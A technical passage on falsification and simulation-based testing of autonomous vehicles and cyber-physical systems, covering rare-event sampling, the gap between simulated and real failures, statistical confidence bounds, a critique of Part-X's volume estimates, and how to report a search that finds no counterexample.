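A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i v_i)^2 / \sum_i v_i^2$, where $v_i$ are the weights. It is low if a few runs dominate the estimate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses it to decide when to update the sampling distribution more cautiously. But the effective sample size depends only on the runs drawn, so it can be high even when the method has missed a failure region. In the example with failures on both sides of zero, the effective sample size of the failures would be about 1,800 out of 10,000 runs, even though the estimate misses half the failure probability.

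Yang and colleagues draw a share of the runs from the original disturbance model, which limits the size of the weights. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10. If the missed failures begin at −3, the 1,000 runs from the original model have about a 74% chance of containing at least one, and the estimate would then jump. If they begin at −4, the chance is only about 3%. These runs therefore help mainly when the missed failures are common enough to appear in a small sample.

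Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They assume that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. If a run passes, all milder runs must then pass too, and the method treats every other run as a possible failure. A neural network simplifies the boundary of the region of possible failures without cutting off any of it. In the experiment with two failure regions, the bounds always contained the true value. However, the assumption can fail in traffic, since a pedestrian who walks faster may be out of the lane before the car arrives.

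Missing a failure region doesn't always matter much to the estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that the usual efficiency criteria are too strict about minor regions, since finding all the important regions can take too much computation when there are many disturbances. For example, if the system failed whenever a disturbance was above 4 or below −6, ignoring the lower region would change the estimate by only 0.003%. But an engineer who hasn't found a region usually can't tell whether it is minor.

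### Sampling many kinds of failure

Another approach is to learn a distribution flexible enough to include many different failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a sample in small steps. The network takes a desired robustness as input and produces a sequence of disturbances. After each batch of simulations, it trains on the runs that have come closest to failure so far, until it produces actual failures.

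To evaluate the method, the researchers collected 1,000 failures for each test problem by plain sampling. They measured coverage, the share of these failures that are close to one the method generated. The table covers two problems, landing a spacecraft on a pad and pulling up an F-16 before it hits the ground.

| Problem | Method | Runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
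| Lander | Cross-entropy, two normal distributions | 0% | – |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy, two normal distributions | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, so low coverage is expected. On the lander, it produced more failures than the diffusion model, but nearly all were alike.

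Diffusion models can still miss failures. Wang and colleagues trained one for each of the four roads the other vehicle could take to their intersection. For the road with 1.5 collisions in a million runs, 21% of the generated runs ended in a collision and coverage was 80%, while the cross-entropy method found no collisions. For vehicles from the west, coverage was only 43%. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model for all four roads. The model missed the other kinds of collision because those with vehicles from the north were much more frequent and dominated the training data.

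Neither Delecki and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues calculate a failure probability from the generated runs. Doing so with importance sampling would require the probability density that the network assigns to each run, which is much harder to compute than the density of a normal distribution. Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computation. Collecting the 1,000 reference failures for the lander took two billion simulations, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core.

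## Whether failures found in simulation are real

The failure rates in the last section are for simulated machines. Those rates, and every counterexample, apply to real machines only if the simulator behaves enough like the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen in reality. False confidence arises when the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

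### How a simulation can be wrong

False alarms have several sources:

- **Physics.** In a study of a small robot car, described below, the simulated car turned left with a radius of about 1 meter. The real car needed 1.8 meters with the same commands.
- **Sensor data.** A network trained on photographs may misread computer graphics that it would never encounter on a road.
- **Other agents.** A simulated pedestrian may walk into the side of a stopped car because his program ignores traffic.
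- **Numerical error.** Simulators compute motion in small time steps, and the errors can add up. Full throttle breaks AT1 by only 0.2 miles per hour, so an error of less than 0.2% in the speed could account for the whole violation.
- **Impossible inputs.** A step signal lets the throttle jump from 0 to 100 in an instant, which no driver's foot can do.

False confidence often comes from what the simulator leaves out. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) tested a driving system that receives other road users' positions by radio from roadside sensors. At a simulated blind intersection, this information reduced the collision rate from 78% to 40%. But the simulator supplied exact positions and did not model network delays, lost messages or outdated data. No search in this simulator could therefore find a crash caused by a position that was two seconds old.

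The same test can also pass in one simulation run and fail in another. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports this for 1% to 5% of its driving tests, depending on how failure is defined. Sometimes the variation comes from the system being tested. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an elevator system whose simulator is deterministic but whose controller assigns elevators with a genetic algorithm, so repeated runs can differ.

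### Why a search finds simulator flaws

To an optimizer, a simulator flaw that lowers robustness is as good as a real failure, so the search will concentrate on it.

Even small random simulator errors can mislead a search. Suppose a car is always safe, with a true safety margin that varies evenly between 1 and 20 meters over the input space. The simulator's error is independent from input to input, with a standard deviation of half a meter. In 1,500 random tests, we would expect only about 0.3 false alarms, because few inputs have a margin near 1 meter. An optimizer concentrates its tests on those inputs, where an error of two standard deviations is enough to produce a simulated violation. In 500 runs near the 1-meter margin, we would expect about 11 false alarms.

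Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched directly for errors in learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict what happens next from past observations and planned actions. In their main task, pushing a T-shaped block, they looked for valid starting conditions that made the predictions badly wrong. Their guided search found a severe error in 54.7% of campaigns of 64 tries, compared with 10.9% for random search. The selected errors remained large when the researchers repeated the tests with new random seeds. A falsification tool would steer toward such errors only if they also lowered robustness.

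### The GoMentum track study

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an earlier version of the driving software that Viswanadha and colleagues tested. The researchers scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a detailed copy of it in a driving simulator.

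In one scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian starts, how far he walks before hesitating, and how long he hesitates. The center of the car had to stay more than 2.5 meters from the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated this requirement.

The researchers chose seven test cases for the track: two failures (F1 and F2), three passes close to failures in the input space (M1 to M3), and two passes with only other passes nearby (S1 and S2). They avoided another group of failures, in which the pedestrian starts late, because the track equipment made these harder to reproduce. A motorized platform pulled a dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs.

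| Test case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Violations on the track | Closest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

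On the track, Fremont and colleagues made eight runs of the two test cases that had failed in simulation. Five of these runs (62.5%) violated the requirement, and in one of the five the car hit the dummy. They also made 15 runs of the five test cases that had passed in simulation, and 14 of these runs (93.3%) met the requirement. They call these figures percentages of test cases, but they are percentages of runs. Both test cases that failed in simulation also failed at least once on the track, and four of the five that passed in simulation never failed there.

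The sample is very small and covers only one car and one scenario. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 24% to 91% for the first percentage and 68% to nearly 100% for the second. Repeated runs of the same case are probably not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The simulation was still informative, because if simulated and real verdicts were unrelated, independent runs would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. The simulated tests were sampled from the Scenic program, so the study doesn't show how well failures found by an optimizer would carry over to the real world.

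In simulation, the car had kept a greater distance in M3 than in S1, so robustness alone gave no reason to expect the violation in M3. The failures near M3 in the input space were a better sign of the risk.

#### Why the verdicts differed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons why the simulated and real tests differed. GPS errors could shift the car's starting point, and a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The simulated laser sensor produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers, which could change its timing.

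To remove the dummy's timing errors from the comparison, researchers simulated each of four track runs five more times using the actual timings. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation in position or time. The simulated paths were 5 to 11 meters or seconds from the real ones on average, and 1 to 4 from each other. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.

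Planning likely caused four of the six violations on the track, as Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and overtaking it. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so a failure that occurred in both settings may have had a different cause in simulation.

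### A small car in four kinds of test

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) examined where simulation and reality diverge. They used two driving systems to steer a small robot car around obstacles on indoor tracks. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and the other was a modular system that locates obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

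They compared pure simulation, reality, and two mixtures of them. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drives but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, software inserts simulated objects into the car's real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Driving system and track | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
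|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system, obstacles on straight stretches | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles at a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles at a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced a false alarm for the camera network at the turn and false confidence in the next two rows. Repeating the simulation would not have revealed either error, because it gave the same result every time.

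Perception explains most of the disagreement. The false alarm persisted when the real car drove with simulated images and disappeared when it used real ones. When the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs. There were few runs, and a robot car in a room is much simpler than a car in traffic, but the study shows that both errors can occur with the same simulator.

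### Simulators learned from data

A video generator can also serve as a simulator for a robot. Given the current camera images and the robot's next movements, it generates the images that should follow, so engineers don't have to model every object and its physics by hand.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of its control policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, so it can help engineers choose between them. But its success rates were too low, so at least some of the failures it produced must be false alarms. The team also added hazards to images of scenes, found potentially unsafe behavior in simulation, and reproduced examples of it on the real robot.

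Two other studies report similar agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success rates for six policies with 90 sessions each. However, the simulation was open-loop. The simulator received each policy's action sequence in advance, so a mistake in the generated images could not affect the robot's next movement, whereas in a falsification campaign it could. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.877 and also compared the kinds of failure, which broadly matched. It ran 20 real trials per policy, so a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

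High correlations do not show that individual failures are real. If a robot fails in 30 of 100 scenes in simulation and in 30 of the same 100 scenes in reality, the failure rates match, but the failures might not overlap at all.

Learned simulators can also hide failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing models tended to show a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that agreement depends on the policies tested, since a simulator may be inaccurate for a controller that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Falsification searches for unusual states, so agreement on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that its counterexamples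 are real.

### Remedies and their limits

Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only 34 of the 235 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Better images or more accurate physics may not change whether a system passes a test.

A failure found in one simulator can be checked in a second. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which lane-keeping software leaves its lane. On average, only 47% of the failures found with one simulator also occurred in the others. Their tool, MultiSim, runs each road on two simulators during the search and favors roads on which both give similarly bad results. This raised the share to 70%, compared with 65% for an earlier method that merges two separate searches. But simulators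 can share simplifications, so a failure that occurs in both may still not be real. Discarding every failure that occurs in only one can also remove real failures that only the better simulator reproduces.

Engineers can make simulated tests more realistic by limiting how fast a throttle may change, or by having the other cars drive according to a model learned from traffic recordings. These constraints remove many unrealistic counterexamples. If they are too tight, they also exclude rare events that do happen, such as a pedestrian turning back for a dropped bag, so testing can miss real failures and make the system seem safer than it is.

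Engineers calibrate a simulator by adjusting it until it reproduces recorded runs, but this works only for conditions similar to those recorded. For one small robot car, the simulated turning radius was 14% too small for right turns and 45% too small for left turns, and the researchers suspect that the calibration had used right turns. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain few near-crashes, the situations that matter most for falsification.

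*Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming* (Kim, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches labeled sensor data for real scenes that match a Scenic program, so engineers can check a simulated failure directly against recordings. For example, if a simulated car fails to detect a vehicle cutting in, they can run the same detector on real images of vehicles cutting in. If the algorithm finds no match, they know which scenes to collect. This is much cheaper than a track test, but it checks only the perception part of the loop.

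Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the machine's actual computer, which can reveal timing problems. Using the actual vehicle also removes most errors in the simulated physics. In the robot-car study, this did not remove the false alarm, because it came from the images. Mixed reality matched the real verdicts best, but it requires a car, a track and a tracking system, and it cannot run faster than real time, so it is better suited to checking a few counterexamples than to a search with 1,500 runs.

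To check a failure found in simulation, an engineer can rerun the scenario several times, vary its inputs slightly and replace the perception system with the true positions of objects. If the failure disappears in any of these tests, the engineer learns something about its cause. How far to trust a failure also depends on what the simulator models well. Test engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning but not perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. A planning failure that persists with perfect perception is therefore a better candidate for a track test than a detector's failure on a rendered image.

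Triage examines only the counterexamples found in simulation, so it can expose false alarms but not scenarios that pass in simulation and fail in reality. To find those, engineers also have to repeat simulated passes in reality, as Fremont and colleagues did in 15 of their 23 track runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired simulated and real runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail, with separate figures for routine scenarios and those close to the limit.

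## What a search that finds no counterexample shows

A campaign can miss a counterexample even with a perfect simulator. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, ask what engineers can conclude when a search uses up its budget without finding a failure. They consider the lack of an answer a major obstacle to using falsification in certification.

### Violations that other tools missed

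No 2026 entrant in Khandait and colleagues' competition found a violation of the steam-condenser requirement, although FReaK had found one in every attempt the year before. Khandait and colleagues report that FReaK needed only 45 simulations on average and that the validator confirmed all ten violations.

In 2026, some tools found counterexamples to CC4 while others found none. CC4 requires that within 30 seconds of every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second period begins in which the last two of five cars stay at least 8 apart. In the free format, ForeSee found a counterexample in eight of ten attempts, all confirmed by the validator, and ATheNA did so in two. Random sampling, ARIsTEO and both of Ψ-TaLiRo's optimizers found none in ten attempts each.

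A tool can miss a violation because its signals cannot produce it or because its search doesn't reach it. ForeSee's CC4 figures are identical in both formats, so they probably come from one experiment with step signals, whereas Ψ-TaLiRo built smooth curves in the free format. The fixed format prescribes the same step signals for every tool, and ARIsTEO also found nothing there, so its search probably didn't reach a violation.

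### What independent random tests establish

Suppose that each run violates the requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ runs then pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure probability after $n$ passes and no failures:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 1,500 simulations pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 0.2%. If the true probability were higher, 1,500 passes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion passes in a row, which would take 95 years at one second per simulation.

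The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to campaigns with failures. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One failure in 1,500 runs raises the upper limit from 0.20% to 0.32%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after 1,500 passes is 0.25%.

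Statistical model checkers run random simulations to estimate the probability that a property holds. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) used one called UPPAAL SMC on a simulated engine with a cooling system. Each experiment took between a few hundred and 26,492 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The larger number is $\ln(2/0.01)/(2 \cdot 0.01^2)$, which is enough for that precision and confidence whatever the true probability is. If every run passes, 459 runs are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%.

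These bounds hold only under certain conditions:

- **Independence.** Each run must be a separate draw from the same distribution. Halton samples don't qualify, because each one depends on its place in the sequence.
- **The right distribution.** The bound applies to the distribution that produced the tests. Khandait (2022), in *Inside the Box*, reports 20,000 random gearbox runs in each format without a violation of AT1, which gives a bound of 0.015%. The bound doesn't apply to drivers who floor the pedal and so break AT1 every time.
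- **An unchanged system.** If engineers repair a fault after run 800, the first 800 runs tested a different system.
- **Complete reporting.** A team that runs ten campaigns and reports only the one without failures has no valid bound.

Engineers can check the same random runs against many requirements, but each additional bound adds to the chance that at least one is wrong. For 20 requirements, replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the formula keeps that chance below 5%. The bound after 1,500 passes then rises from 0.2% to 0.4%.

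### Why an optimizer's runs don't support the same bound

An optimizer chooses each input based on earlier results, so its runs are not independent. If it settles in a safe region, its last 1,000 simulations may add almost nothing to what the first few showed.

For example, failures fill 1% of the input space in the two-input model of Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, but the model's robustness leads a search away from them. With the usual minimum and maximum rules, 17 of 20 attempts of up to 1,000 simulations found no failure. In these attempts, the formula would have given an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true value. A valid 95% bound should be wrong in at most about one attempt in 20.

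An optimizer can also be far more likely than random sampling to find a counterexample when one exists, as several tools were on AT1. A search that finds none may then be stronger evidence than the same number of random tests that find none, but the formula cannot show how much stronger. Importance sampling can correct for an uneven choice of tests only if the probability of choosing each test is known, and most optimizers don't provide it.

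A simple remedy is to set aside part of the budget for independent random runs and calculate the bound from those alone. If a campaign has 100 random runs followed by 1,400 guided ones, and all pass, the random runs give a bound of about 3%.

### Convergence theorems

Some search methods come with a proof that they eventually find the global minimum. For simulated annealing on a finite set of inputs, the classical result requires the temperature to fall very slowly, for example as

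$$T_k = \frac{c}{\ln(k+1)}$$

where $k$ is the step number and $c$ is at least as large as the deepest climb needed to escape a local minimum. The probability that the search is at a global minimum then approaches 1 as the number of steps grows without limit.

Simulated annealing can take a very long time to converge. Suppose the search can leave a local minimum only by accepting a step that raises the robustness by 10. With $c = 10$, it accepts such a step at iteration $k$ with probability $e^{-10/T_k} = 1/(k+1)$. If one proposal in 100 is such a step, the expected number of accepted escapes is about 0.07 in 1,500 simulations and 0.09 in 15,000. This number eventually exceeds any limit, as the theorem requires, but running ten times as many simulations raises it by only about 0.02.

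Engineers usually don't know how large $c$ must be, and in most practical campaigns they lower the temperature faster than the theorem allows. Convergence is also a weak reason to choose a search method, because random sampling converges too. Random sampling eventually finds any failure region with positive volume, but it needs about three million simulations for a 95% chance of finding a region that makes up a millionth of the input space.

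### Part-X

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to give an answer after a limited number of simulations. It estimates the falsification volume, which is the fraction of the input space that consists of counterexamples. Part-X is one of Ψ-TaLiRo's optimizers, and in the competition it had up to 2,000 simulations per attempt. It works as follows:

1. Cut the input space into two boxes of equal size.
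2. Simulate at least 20 inputs in each box, then add 20 more that Bayesian optimization chooses for low robustness.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each box. Separate models can handle a robustness that jumps from one region to another.
4. Calculate a range of plausible robustness values across the box. If the whole range is positive, label the box as satisfying the requirement, and if it is all negative, as violating it.
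5. Cut the undecided boxes again and repeat. Labeled boxes still receive some simulations, and Part-X withdraws a label if the new results contradict it.

Part-X then uses the fitted models to estimate how much of the space has negative robustness. It can also make this estimate from tests that another tool has already run, without new simulations. Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023) suggest in the journal version, *Part-X*, that engineers add tests until they have enough confidence in the estimated probability of undiscovered violations.

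#### A check against random sampling

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 results with such estimates, and Khandait and colleagues did not analyze them in depth. The same figures appear in Khandait's thesis, along with results of random sampling on the same models. Dividing the number of violations that random sampling found by the number of simulations gives a direct estimate of the falsification volume. The table compares these estimates with Part-X's 95% intervals.

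| Requirement and format | Part-X attempts with a violation | Part-X interval | Estimate from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 (engine speed), free | 10 of 10 | 9.5% to 18% | 13% |
| AT6b (speed at low engine speed), free | 10 of 10 | 9.5% to 29% | 0.4% |
| Magnet, standard tolerance, free | 10 of 10 | 48% to 88% | 2.6% |
| AT54 (fourth gear), free | 3 of 10 | 0 to 0.0036% | 0.024% |
| AT52 (second gear), fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
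| CCx (gaps between five cars), fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| AT51 (first gear), free | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.005% |

For AT52, Part-X found a violation in every attempt, yet its upper bound on the falsification volume is zero. Rounding can't explain the zero, because the results use scientific notation and show other values as small as 0.0027%. Random sampling needed about 74 simulations per violation.

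The intervals can also be too high. If at least 48% of the magnet's inputs led to a violation, Part-X should have found one almost immediately, but it took 15 simulations on average. For AT6b, it took an average of 212 simulations.

#### Possible causes

Part-X and random sampling probably searched the same input space for the gearbox, since the thesis lists a single set of control points, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Even if the spaces differed, that couldn't explain why Part-X's bound is zero when Part-X itself found violations.

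A more likely cause is how the intervals are calculated. In an F-16 experiment, the published intervals match the average of the repeated estimates plus or minus about two standard deviations, with negative values set to zero. Such an interval measures how much the estimates vary, not how far they are from the true value. If all ten attempts estimate a volume of zero, the upper bound is also zero. Part-X showed a similar problem on Himmelblau's function, a standard optimization test problem. Its estimates of the area where the function is below a threshold were very consistent and averaged about 17.65, but plain sampling gave 17.03.

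Plateaus could explain why the estimates for AT52 were zero. Part-X estimates each box's variance from the results in that box. If all the sampled inputs have the same positive robustness, as can happen with gear requirements, the estimated variance is zero. Part-X then labels the box as satisfying the requirement with no uncertainty, even if the box contains failures.

Where Part-X did find a violation, the fitted model may predict negative robustness only very close to it. With ten control points, a region that extends 10% of the range on either side of the violation in every dimension makes up $0.2^{10}$, or about one ten-millionth, of the space. If Part-X measures volume by checking the model at 10,000 random points, as its settings suggest, it will almost certainly miss such a region. The published results do not include the individual estimates, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

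The budget of 2,000 simulations is also small for ten dimensions. Each undecided box takes at least 20 new simulations, so the budget covers at most about 100 boxes, while halving all ten dimensions once would produce 1,024 boxes.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much of the space Part-X mislabels. The proofs assume that robustness is smooth within regions and that the settings of the Gaussian processes are known, whereas in practice Part-X has to estimate them. They build on a result for a single box with $n$ samples, all consistent with its label. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the mislabeled share is at most

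$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P} + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

where $P$ is a probability between 0 and 1 that comes from the fitted model. Even in the best case, $P = 1$, a box with 40 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$ has a limit of 28%. With all 2,000 simulations in one box, it is still about 1%. The theorem therefore cannot justify an upper bound of zero.

Part-X is still useful as a search method. It reliably found violations of AT1, and its boxes show engineers where to test next. But its intervals are not reliable enough to be evidence of safety.

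### Coverage measures

According to Corso and colleagues, one reason to end a campaign without a counterexample is that the tests have sufficiently covered the space of possible scenarios. What counts as sufficient depends heavily on how engineers measure coverage.

Suppose a campaign has 1,500 runs, each with random values for ten parameters, and engineers divide each parameter's range into ten parts. The table shows the expected coverage by three measures.

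| What the tests should include | Number of combinations | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of parts for any two values | 4,500 | nearly 100% |
| Every combination of parts for any three values | 120,000 | 78% |
| Every combination of parts for all ten values | 10 billion | 0.000015% |

Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss failures that depend on more than two values. Violations of AT1 can depend on six values, and failures of Deshmukh and colleagues' test model depend on eight.

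Other measures count the discrete modes that the system has entered, such as the gears of a car. Khandait gives an example with two starting coordinates between −1 and 1. The system enters an unsafe region only if it starts in a square that covers 0.25% of the starting space, where different equations apply. Robustness is also low elsewhere in the space, where trajectories pass close to an unsafe region without entering it, so an ordinary search may concentrate there. Khandait's method, PySOAR-C, adds a local search that steers toward unvisited modes.

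Visiting every mode doesn't test every way of passing through them. A campaign can use all four gears without shifting into fourth and back out within 2.5 seconds, the sequence that violates AT54. Coverage also can't include anything outside the input space, such as a short tap on the throttle between two control points or a pedestrian who isn't in the scenario. Most coverage measures give a likely situation the same weight as one that almost never occurs.

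### An empty search as evidence

Defenders of falsification can accept all of this and still argue that a thorough search that finds no counterexample should increase confidence in a system. Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues note that passed tests can serve as evidence in a safety argument.

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let $b$ be the belief, before the campaign, that the input space contains a violation, and $d$ the chance that the campaign would find one if it existed. After an empty campaign, the belief should be

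$$\frac{b\,(1-d)}{1 - b\,d}$$

Starting from a belief of $b = 0.5$ that a violation exists, a campaign that finds no counterexample lowers that belief to 9% if it had a 90% chance of detecting an existing violation, but only to 33% if it had a 50% chance. The result also depends on the starting belief. An engineer who was 90% sure of a violation should still consider it 47% likely after a campaign with a 90% chance of detection finds nothing.

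After a campaign finds no violation, a different search method or signal shape is often more informative than another attempt with the same one. If ten campaigns each had an independent 50% chance of detecting an existing violation, ten empty results would lower the belief that there is one from 50% to 0.1%. But suppose the tool always finds one half of the possible violations and never finds the other half, perhaps because its signals can't produce them. Each campaign still has a 50% chance of detection, but the first empty result lowers the belief to 33% and the other nine don't change it. Many tools in the competition were closer to this second case, because they succeeded in either all ten attempts or none.

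### Estimating the chance of detection

The result depends on $d$, which engineers usually have to guess. They can estimate it by planting faults, such as a delayed brake or a changed threshold in the controller. They first confirm that each planted fault causes a violation, then run the same campaign on each faulty version.

If the campaign finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the estimated chance of detection is 90%, but the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 68% to 99%. Starting from $b = 0.5$, the belief after a campaign that finds no counterexample on the real system is therefore between about 1% and 24%. By the zero-failure formula, a tool that finds none of ten planted faults could still have a chance of detection as high as 26%.

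Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. In a mature product, earlier tests have removed the obvious faults, so the remaining ones are those that tests tend to miss. Engineers should therefore plant faults of different sizes and see at what size the search starts to miss them.

In an experiment with the F-16, Pedrielli and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting altitude, which determines how many combinations of initial roll, pitch and yaw lead to a crash. They ran each method 50 times and report a budget of up to 5,000 simulations for Part-X and 250,000 for random sampling. The last two columns show the estimated number of failing inputs per million.

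| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X: runs with a violation | Random sampling: runs with a violation | Part-X estimate | Random estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 679 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |

Raising the aircraft's altitude from 2,338 to 2,338.4 feet reduced Part-X's detection rate from 70% to 8%. Violations exist at the higher altitude, but 46 of the 50 runs found none. If a run has an 8% chance of detecting a violation that exists, a run that finds none lowers the estimated probability of a violation only from 50% to 48%.

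It is unclear whether a violation exists at 2,338.5 feet. Part-X's estimate of about three in a million is positive, but the estimates in the rows above were probably too high as well. The lowest point that Part-X found in the flight rises almost exactly with the starting altitude, which suggests that the failures end at around 2,338.45 feet.

### Reporting an empty campaign

"No violation found" is too little information for anyone to judge the result. A useful report would state:

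- **The system and requirement.** This includes the versions of the model, simulator and controller, and the exact formula with its tolerances.
- **The input space.** Readers need the range of every input, the shape of the signals, the number and timing of the control points, and important situations that the space leaves out.
- **The search.** The report should give the method, its settings, the budget and the number of attempts, including abandoned attempts and simulations spent on tuning.
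- **The closest call.** The lowest robustness and the input that produced it allow others to continue the search. It also helps to know whether robustness was still falling when the budget ran out.
- **Tests that could have failed.** For a requirement with a trigger, such as AT6b, the report should say how many runs met the trigger condition. The other runs passed automatically.
- **Independent random runs.** The report should list these separately, with their distribution and the resulting upper bound.
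- **Coverage.** A percentage means little without the measure behind it.
- **Detection tests.** The report should describe the planted faults and say how many the campaign found, including how detection changed as the faults became smaller.

For the condenser, such a report might state that a search over 20 equal steps of steam flow found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations, and that the search did not include pulses with adjustable timing. A reader would then know to try such pulses, which Breach used to falsify this requirement in 2021.

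## How falsification differs from proof and how the two combine

Even a thorough campaign simulates only some of the allowed inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. With $M(x_0, u)$ again standing for a simulated trajectory, the two goals are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Proof:} \quad & M(x_0, u) \text{ meets } \varphi \text{ for every allowed } x_0 \text{ and } u \\
\text{Falsification:} \quad & M(x_0, u) \text{ violates } \varphi \text{ for some allowed } x_0 \text{ and } u
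\end{aligned}
$$

Either attempt can end without an answer, as Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out. That makes four possible results:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | One trajectory of the executable model violates the requirement | How many other inputs fail, and how likely they are |
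| Search without a counterexample | The simulated trajectories meet the requirement | All other inputs |
| Proof | Every trajectory of the mathematical model meets the requirement, if the stated assumptions hold | Inputs and time spans outside the assumptions |
| Proof attempt without a verdict | Nothing about safety | Whether the requirement holds |

All four results depend on the requirement and the model. If the formula does not express what the engineer meant, a proof and a simulation miss the same violations.

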